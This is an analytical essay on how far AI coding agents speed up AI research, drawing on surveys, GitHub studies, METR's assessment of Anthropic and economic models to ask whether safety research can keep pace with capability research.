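AI may also affect how people become experts. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI and some without. AI did not make them significantly faster on average, and those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards (*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, 2026). Participants who left most of the work to the AI scored below 40%. Those who asked it for explanations, or checked its answers against their own understanding, did about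 as well as people without AI, though they may also have been more eager to learn.

Safety groups are already short of experienced researchers. If their newcomers delegate everything to agents, the groups may run more experiments now but later have fewer people who can tell when an agent's result is wrong.

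## Why more code does not mean equally more research

The trials timed single tasks, but research involves many tasks, and AI speeds up only some of them. A large speedup in coding therefore produces a smaller speedup in research. The difference between the two may also vary between safety and capability teams, even if their coding agents are equally good.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, to calculate how much faster a whole program runs when one part of it gets faster. The same arithmetic works for a job. If coding takes up a share *p* of someone's time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes this many times as fast:

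1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

If an agent makes coding eight times as fast, a researcher who spends half her week coding becomes about 1.8 times as fast overall (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8)). Even an agent that wrote all her code instantly would only double her speed, because the other half of her work would take as long as before.

Once coding is this fast, a better agent adds little, and the share of time someone spends coding matters much more. With the same agent, a person who codes for 80% of the week becomes 3.3 times as fast, while a person who codes for 20% becomes only 1.2 times as fast. If engineers who maintain training software code for most of the week and alignment theorists code for little of it, the agent will help capability work far more. An alignment researcher who runs experiments all day may be closer to the engineers. No AI company appears to publish how much time its safety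 and capability staff spend coding.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses AI to develop AI, gives an example of Amdahl's law. As engineers produced more code, human code review became a bottleneck. Staff also came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, they do more of the tasks that have become easier, and the extra work may be less valuable than what they did before.

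### METR's survey of speed and value

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked technical workers about both speed and value. The 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent estimated a threefold gain in speed.

METR asked about value in three ways. The questions included how long respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's, and how many copies of them without AI their team would need to hire to replace them. The medians for the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2. On one question, respondents put their value gain at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027.

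Even a little low-value work can push the speed gain far above the value gain. In one of METR's examples, an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 120 hours without AI. The whole week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, so her speed gain is 156 / 40 = 3.9, however little the website is worth. METR expected many cases like this and was surprised that the gap between speed and value was not larger.

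The value estimates are also open to doubt. In METR's 2025 trial, developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in the survey, and they may have had unusual views about AI. Two of the value questions should have produced nearly equivalent answers but did not.

METR also examined seven people who had claimed a value gain of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see public work by two and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others, whose descriptions did not fit its sense of what agents can do. A fifth probably had agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. It knew too little about the last two to judge. METR still considers the medians plausible.

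Anthropic's own staff gave higher estimates. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 people in its research teams was that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude cases like the website. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

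METR's own employees reported the lowest value gains of any group in its survey. As METR works on AI safety, this could be a sign that safety researchers gain less from AI. METR offers four possible explanations:

- Its staff know that people tend to overestimate their gains, and correct their answers towards the truth.
- They know this but correct too far.
- They do different tasks from the other respondents.
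- They are less able to switch to tasks where AI would help them most.

Only the last two explanations would mean that METR's staff really gain less than others. METR leans weakly towards the first, in which case its staff may gain as much as everyone else and the other respondents' estimates are too high. The survey does not show which explanation is right, and METR is only one safety organisation, so the result is weak evidence at best.

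### From code to finished software

Records of completed work don't depend on anyone's memory or optimism. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used such records to follow more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, then compared how the two developers' output changed over the following weeks.

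They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Measure of output | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Files changed | 3.9-fold |
| Commits (saved batches of related changes) | 2.8-fold |
| Pull requests | 2.5-fold |
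| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3-fold |

The gain shrinks at almost every step from writing code to giving people something they can use. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that humans still do at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Zero would mean that the two are needed in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels, so an estimate this low implies that a lot of extra code achieves little unless people also do more.

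Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. Developers released more new apps from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not increase in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

These results may not fully apply to research. Most code at an AI company never becomes a public release, and a researcher can learn something from an experiment without releasing anything. A count of releases also misses any increase in the number of improvements each release contains. But research also has late stages, such as deciding what a result means and whether to act on it, that more code does little to speed up.

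*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a single company in more detail. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The firm paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

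Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same months and attributed a 1.46-fold increase to the developer's own use of AI. The rest came from changes that affected the whole company at once, which could include better AI models. Developers gained only about 12% when they first adopted the tools and more as they kept using them. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and other statistical methods gave smaller estimates.

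The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Bug fixes and new features increased more than routine maintenance. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same, so there was no sign of a sudden fall in quality. However, He and colleagues did not measure how useful the added code was, and a count of reversals misses code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

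Human reviewers could not keep up. Each had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Something similar may be happening in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. It reports that humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and that the rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for much of it.

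When code gets less review, security engineers have more to do. If engineers merge twice as much code with as many flaws per line, there are twice as many flaws to find, and colleagues will have already caught a smaller share of them. AI reviewers can take over some of this work, but Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

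At the software firm, adopting AI also raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase was not statistically significant. This supports the idea that agents help more with the small, new programs that alignment researchers often write than with security fixes in old code. However, capability researchers' experiments may also be new code. The firm's newer projects also used more modern technology, so the code's age may not fully explain the difference.

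### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality.

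In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that the figure nonetheless implies an uplift of more than 2. Amdahl's law gives only 1.8 when half of a job becomes eight times as fast, but the figure measures how much code was written, not how fast. Under Amdahl's law, a researcher who works 1.8 times as fast also writes 1.8 times as much code, because each project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding was half of the job, her code output could at most double. Anthropic's engineers wrote eight times as much, so either they can use extra code without a matching increase in other work, or much of the extra code is of little use.

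Kwa begins with the first possibility. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI does not speed up anything else, that a line of code is as useful as it used to be, and that people divide their time in the way that produces the most research. In the simplest version of his model, research output is:

research = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This calculation uses an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work, but other values give almost the same answer.

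If the elasticity is 0.5, extra code is not much use without more of the other work, so researchers would cut coding to 17% of their week. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they would have to code about 23 times as fast. The time freed for other work would bring the uplift to 2.75. If the elasticity is 2, code can replace much of the other work, so researchers would spend 83% of their time coding and would need to be only 4.8 times as fast. The uplift would be 2.91. The two results are close because a lower elasticity makes extra code less useful but implies a larger coding speedup. These effects nearly cancel here because they cancel almost exactly when code output rises by a factor of e², about 7.4, which happens to be close to 8.

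Kwa infers that the elasticity is probably at least 0.5, since lower values require implausibly fast coding. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25, which in Kwa's model would mean that Anthropic's researchers code about 270 times as fast as before and spend only 1.5% of their time on it. The two elasticities measure slightly different things, because Demirer and colleagues studied successive stages of software production and Kwa studied the parts of a researcher's job. But if code and other work are as hard to substitute for each other in research as in software, it is more likely that engineers are producing more code than is useful.

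Kwa considers several reasons the extra code could be worth less. One is that AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. In his model, if half of coding time before AI went to unimportant code, AI makes that code about 23 times as fast to write and important code only 2.8 times as fast. The uplift is then about 2.5.

AI may also write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who completed both kinds of task added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's figure of 8 by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times, even though AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025.

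Kwa's colleague Nate Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible for a single researcher but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one measure. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. In Kwa's simplest model, that gives an uplift of about 1.6.

| Assumption about the extra code | Uplift |
|---|---|
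| Each line is as useful as before | 2.75–2.91 |
| AI speeds up unimportant code more | 2.33–2.66 |
| The same, and AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 1.84–2.08 |
| Rush's example, in Kwa's simplest model | About 1.6 |

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. He concedes that people at METR generate a lot of barely useful code, such as when they redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Researchers may also write more code because working with agents is fun, in which case the time they spend on it doesn't reliably show how valuable the code is.

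Work that nobody would have done by hand can still be useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. No manager would have assigned someone to it for that long, so the speed gain is a poor measure of the benefit. But Anthropic still got more reliable software.

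The uplift could also be higher than Kwa's estimate, because he assumes AI helps only with coding. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the simplest version of his model would give an uplift of 3.2 instead of 2.8. In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. This is compatible with an uplift above 2, because the pace of progress also depends on compute.

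Kwa's most important assumption for comparing safety and capability work is that coding takes up half of working time. He chose this share for simplicity and has substantial doubts about it. If code output rises eightfold, his simplest formula gives an uplift of 1.5 for someone who used to spend 20% of the week coding and 5.3 for someone who spent 80%. The eightfold increase is an average over everyone who contributes code at Anthropic, including people who build its products, so safety researchers' output may have risen by much more or much less.

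### What the companies' data show about safety teams

The most detailed public breakdown by team comes from a December 2025 study by Anthropic of its own staff (Anthropic, 2025). The company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It also used an automated tool to analyse 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August.

The transcripts show what each team used Claude Code for:

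| Team | Notable use in August 2025 | Share of the team's use |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Building new features, often to run extra experiments | 54.6% |
| Security | Understanding code, especially its security implications | 48.9% |
| Alignment & Safety | Building visual interfaces, often to display data | 7.5% |

Visual interfaces made up only a small part of the alignment team's AI use, and the share was almost the same in the post-training team, at 7.4%. Anthropic highlighted this use because it was more common in the alignment team than elsewhere, not because it was the team's main activity. It does not support the conclusion that capability researchers were using AI to run more experiments while alignment researchers used it to make charts.

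The figures are also shares of each team's use, so two teams with the same mix of tasks would have identical rows even if one used Claude Code ten times as much as the other. The figures don't measure how much time the agent saved, either. A security engineer who asks Claude to explain an unfamiliar program may save a day of reading, or may have to read the program anyway to check the explanation. One security engineer told the interviewers that Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", with a flaw that only an experienced person would notice.

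In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, staff across the company estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive as a result. They also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. The survey asked people which team they were on and whether they mainly did research or engineering, but Anthropic did not publish these estimates by team. A breakdown would have been very uncertain because there were so few respondents. About half were recruited through direct messages to people in 20 teams, which yielded only around three replies per team. The answers were not anonymous, so some people may have exaggerated how much their employer's product helped them. The survey also predates the large increase in code at Anthropic in 2026.

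OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) has much newer data but does not separate safety from capability teams. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices. Coding agents across the research organisation were running for 3.1 working days for every day of human work, and experiments per researcher had reached a record high.

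OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures. People still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Compute had also grown, so AI was not the only reason researchers ran more experiments.

AI companies could fill this gap with fairly little effort. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies survey staff regularly and compare the reported gains of, for example, safety and pre-training teams. Giving both teams the same research tasks with and without AI would be more reliable but take much more effort. METR's experience suggests asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers as well as the researchers themselves.

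Managers' answers would be especially useful in this comparison. If safety researchers are more familiar with METR's finding that people overestimate their gains, they may give lower estimates than capability researchers who benefit just as much. A survey of the researchers alone could then show a difference in gains between the two fields that doesn't exist.

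## How faster researchers translate into faster progress

AI companies could measure uplift accurately in every team and still not know how fast safety and capability research were advancing, because researchers who work four times as fast still have to wait for chips and use up the easy problems sooner. One way to connect uplift with pace is to measure how much a company's progress has sped up, then infer how much faster its researchers must be working. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR the data to measure the speedup in progress, but only for capability work.

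### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

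The main public measure in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, so that weak old models and strong new ones fit on the same scale. METR compared how fast the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since.

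| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, one year brings almost as much progress as two years used to. METR gives two possible reasons for the much lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so comparing them with those companies' models would understate its progress.

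Anthropic's own estimates are similar. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a speedup factor just below 2, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

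A single large jump in scores could also make the line steeper. Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its earlier Opus models, and the increase in size might raise scores once without making later progress any faster. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are consistent with this explanation, but thinks the unreleased ones rule it out. Adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A commenter in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. The slope matters more for the race between safety and capability, because a jump shortens safety researchers' time once, while a steeper slope keeps shortening it.

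### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

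Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because much of the evidence is redacted. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR also acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

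In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a rival explanation, that Anthropic's speedup may come from the same advance in training that sped up OpenAI earlier. The rate of improvement of OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, at about the time the company introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's rate did not change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025.

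This is a good objection to inferring the 80% from the graph. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the 2024 acceleration likewise seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models. So a company's rate of progress can double without much help from AI systems doing research. To answer the objection, METR would need its evidence about what is sustaining the faster rate now, and Anthropic removed most of that evidence. The measured acceleration is much better supported than any claim about its cause.

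The assessment also leaves out safety work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. It would have given outsiders their first independent figure to compare with the company's own estimate of 6%. The index measures performance on tasks with clear answers, and Epoch AI warns that tasks whose results are harder to verify may not have seen the same acceleration. Much alignment research consists of such tasks.

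### Google DeepMind's contrary report

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research and development, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety and security report for its model of that name. Some parts were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

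Seven weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. He told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in how good the Gemini 4 models were and how quickly they came out (Faisal 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The company released four versions between 13 October and 18 November.

The report is stronger evidence than the interview because it compares the company's progress with a trend. Four releases in five weeks may mean only that the company has become faster at finishing and packaging models, which is useful to customers but can happen without capabilities rising faster. Still, both accounts could be true. AI may have sped up Google DeepMind's researchers by an amount too small to change the trend, and a simple model of research shows how large that amount could be.

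### A model of labour and compute

Suppose a field's pace of progress depends on labour, *L*, and compute for experiments, *C*, each measured as a multiple of its level in some starting year:

pace = *L*^*a* × *C*^(1 − *a*)

The exponent *a* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the pace of progress depends on labour rather than compute. If *a* is 0.5, 1% more labour makes progress about 0.5% faster, and so does 1% more compute. If *a* is 1, compute makes no difference. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace whatever the value of *a*.

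AI enters the formula through labour. An uplift of 4 has the same effect as multiplying *L* by 4, so with *a* = 0.5 and unchanged compute, the pace doubles. To double it again, the uplift has to reach 16. Economists call this form Cobb–Douglas, and Greenblatt's formula uses it with *a* = 0.55.

The formula assumes that more labour can always make up for scarce compute, though at a worsening rate. A researcher with few chips can choose experiments more carefully or test her ideas on a smaller model. But she can only do this up to a point, so the formula becomes less reliable as labour grows relative to compute.

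### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) used this kind of model to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She arrives at an uplift of about 10 in three steps.

A model's capability depends on how much compute is used in training and how well the developer uses it. Researchers improve the second by finding better algorithms and designs, which Anthropic sometimes calls "compute multipliers" because they have the same effect as extra chips. AI assistance speeds up this software progress but does not build more chips, so software progress must speed up by more than overall capability progress does.

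Suppose that in a normal year training compute grows fourfold and better software makes each unit of compute four times as effective. Together they are worth a 16-fold increase in compute. To double the pace, a company needs two such years' progress in one, or a 16 × 16 = 256-fold increase. If training compute still grows only fourfold, software has to supply the remaining factor of 64, which is three normal years of software progress (4 × 4 × 4). If software had supplied two-thirds of earlier progress instead of half, it would need to improve 2.5 times as fast as normal. Cotra's figure for this step is 2.5–3, which she widens to 2–3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

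In her second step, she infers the labour uplift from the acceleration in software progress. She assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally, so *a* is 0.5 and the uplift must be the square of the acceleration. An acceleration of between 2 and 3 therefore implies an uplift of between 4 and 9.

The third step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. A company that makes two years' progress in one uses up two years' worth of the easier discoveries. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute offset this and kept the pace steady. At a faster pace, problems get harder sooner, but the human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace.

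Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose each normal year's worth of software progress makes the next year's worth take 30% more research effort, and growth in staff and compute supplies the extra 30% each year. For AI to make software progress 2.5 times as fast, the uplift must start at 2.5² ≈ 6.3. After six months, the company has made 1.25 years' worth of progress instead of half a year's, and the uplift must be 9.3 to keep that pace. After a full year, it must be 13.7. If the uplift stayed at 6.3, progress would slow down.

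Cotra stresses that the figure of 10 is very uncertain, though she finds it surprisingly close to the roughly 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff report informally. That agreement is only mild support, since people in METR's studies have overestimated how much AI helps them. An uplift of 10 is worth more than giving each researcher nine assistants. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have helped Anthropic as much.

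Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter. The first row below uses the high end of Cotra's range before the third step. METR's 80% is taken to mean that AI caused 80% of the increase above the earlier rate.

| Assumptions | Software progress | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability progress doubled, all because of AI; software supplied half of earlier progress; *a* = 0.5 | 3.0 times as fast | 9.0 |
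| Software supplied two-thirds of earlier progress | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Labour matters more (*a* = 0.7) | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Experimental compute is 50% above its old trend | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Acceleration is 1.9, with 80% from AI | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Acceleration is 1.4, with 80% from AI | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The result depends most on how much progress has sped up. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 is right, the uplift is 2.7 instead of 9. The result also depends on the row for experimental compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli's doubt about AI's role concerned the compute available for research, which can grow faster even when training compute does not.

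The last row is close to an estimate by Kwa based on entirely different evidence, the amount of code Anthropic's engineers wrote in the second quarter of 2026. Kwa put the uplift there at about 2.5, which would make overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast under Cotra's assumptions for the first two steps. The models improved between that quarter and October, so the uplift may have grown. But a rise from 2.5 to 10 in a few months would be very steep, so it is unlikely that both estimates are right. They would be consistent if the acceleration were nearer 1.4 or AI played a smaller role.

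By the same arithmetic, Google DeepMind could have useful AI assistance and no visible acceleration. An uplift of 1.5 would speed up software progress by 22%, and overall capability progress by 11% if software accounts for half of it. METR's confidence interval for Anthropic runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so an 11% change would be very hard to detect in data of this quality.

### When inputs cannot replace each other

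In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones treats research as a large set of tasks, some of which machines can do. He drops the assumption that more of one input can always make up for less of another. How much AI speeds up a field then depends on the share of tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

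In Jones's model, the parameter θ (theta) is always negative and sets the strength of the bottlenecks. When θ is close to 0, doing a lot of one task largely makes up for doing little of another, as in the Cobb–Douglas formula. As θ becomes more negative, progress depends increasingly on whichever task is going worst. In the extreme case, the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, which gives Amdahl's law.

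If AI does a share γ (gamma) of the tasks and delivers *k* times as much work per dollar as people do, Jones's main result implies that a fixed budget buys this many times as much progress as it would with people alone:

(γ × *k*^(−*b*) + 1 − γ)^(−1/*b*), where *b* = θ ÷ (θ − 1)

This assumes that the research team divides its budget between AI and people in the best possible way. The table applies the formula.

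| Strength of bottlenecks | AI does half the tasks, 10 times as much per dollar | Half, 100 times | Half, without limit | 90% of tasks, 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak (θ near 0) | 3.2 | 10 | No limit | 63 |
| Moderate (θ = −1) | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 | 28 |
| Strong (θ = −3) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 15 |
| Fixed proportions | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 9 |

With moderate bottlenecks, an AI that can do half the tasks in research can make research at most four times as fast, no matter how well it does them. Extending the same AI to 90% of the tasks makes research 28 times as fast. So once an AI is very good at the tasks it can do, extending it to more tasks speeds up research much more than improving it further on the old ones.

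Jones also calculates that a small improvement in AI speeds up research by the percentage improvement multiplied by AI's share of research spending. With moderate bottlenecks and half the tasks automated, that share falls from 50% when AI costs the same as people to 9% when it does 100 times as much work per dollar, because the savings on automated tasks are spent on the human ones. At that point, making AI 10% better speeds up research by less than 1%.

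The same reasoning applies to labour and compute. Suppose the two matter equally at the start, but θ is −1. With compute fixed, extra labour could then at most double the speed of software progress, while Cotra's chain requires it to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If capability progress at Anthropic really has doubled because of AI labour, compute must be a weaker bottleneck than in this example, at least so far. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the evidence Anthropic withheld included details of bottlenecks.

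### Both fields in one model

Nobody appears to have estimated *a* for safety research. It is probably higher than for capability research, because safety work tends to need fewer chips. The exponents in this example are invented to show how the comparison works.

Let *a* be 0.5 for capability research and 0.8 for safety research, and hold compute fixed in both. If AI gives capability researchers an uplift of 8, their field advances 8^0.5 = 2.8 times as fast as before. Safety researchers with the same uplift would advance 8^0.8 = 5.3 times as fast, almost twice the capability pace. They do not need that much to keep up. Their field matches the capability pace when

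uplift^0.8 = 2.8

which gives an uplift of about 3.7. Safety can therefore gain less than half as much from AI tools and still hold its position. With an uplift of only 2, it would advance 1.7 times as fast and fall behind.

The table gives the safety uplift needed to keep pace with a capability uplift of 8 under other exponents.

| Capability exponent | Capability pace | Safety exponent 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
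|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.9 times | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 times | 8.0 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.7 | 4.3 times | 18.4 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

Safety's advantage comes from the difference between the two exponents. If capability research depends on labour as much as safety research does, the advantage disappears and the fields need equal uplifts. The table also helps interpret METR's assessment. If AI labour really doubled the pace of capability progress without extra chips, this is some evidence that the capability exponent is not very low, which weakens the case that a shortage of compute will hold capability research back.

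As capability uplift rises, safety uplift must also rise to keep pace, though by less. With exponents of 0.5 for capabilities and 0.8 for safety, safety uplift must grow by about 54% each time capability uplift doubles. If Cotra's estimate of 10 is right for capability researchers at Anthropic, safety researchers there would need an uplift of 4.2.

Whether alignment researchers can reach the uplift they need depends on what share of their tasks AI can do. Suppose AI can do half of them, the other half is conceptual work that is hard to check, and the bottlenecks are moderate (θ = −1). If Jones's formula describes the team's uplift, an AI that does 100 times as much per dollar gives an uplift of 3.3, which is below the 3.7 needed to match a capability uplift of 8. Even a perfect AI would give only 4, or 6.3 if it could do 60% of the tasks. A modest difference in the share of alignment research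 that AI can do may therefore determine which field gains on the other.

Growth in compute also helps capability research more than safety research. Safety research depends less on compute, which is an advantage when compute is scarce, but that advantage shrinks as compute grows. Suppose both fields' compute quadruples in a year, roughly the recent growth in Anthropic's compute spending. This doubles the pace of capability research (4^0.5) but makes safety research only 1.3 times as fast (4^0.2). To keep up, safety researchers would need an uplift of about 6.2, instead of the 3.7 they would need if compute stayed constant.

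### Whether AI is loosening the compute limit

AI that chooses better experiments can have the same effect as extra chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them so that programming skill would not affect the result. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and compared the model with the best human attempt on each task.

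Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. Models' efficiency on the test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

In the two-field example, suppose AI also makes experimental compute go 2.3 times as far in both fields, on top of the capability uplift of 8. Capability research then advances 4.3 times as fast as before (8^0.5 × 2.3^0.5). The compute gain speeds up safety research by only 18%, so safety researchers need an uplift of 5.0 to keep pace.

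| How much further AI makes compute go | Capability pace | Safety uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.8 times | 3.7 |
| 2.3 times | 4.3 times | 5.0 |
| 4.6 times | 6.1 times | 6.5 |
| 9.2 times | 8.6 times | 8.4 |

By the last row, safety researchers need a larger uplift than capability researchers have. The turning point comes when AI multiplies the usefulness of compute by 8, as it does capability labour. Capability research is then eight times as fast whatever its exponent, because both of its inputs have grown eightfold. If efficiency kept doubling every three months, it would rise from 2.3 to 8 in under six months.

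Progress may be slower than this for several reasons. The experts in the test may have been less careful with compute than researchers who have to compete for it every day. They may also do better with an AI adviser, so a comparison with people who already use AI would better show what a company gains from a better model. Some questions about large models also require large experiments. A researcher testing whether a training method still works at full scale can avoid wasted attempts, but she eventually has to train at full scale.

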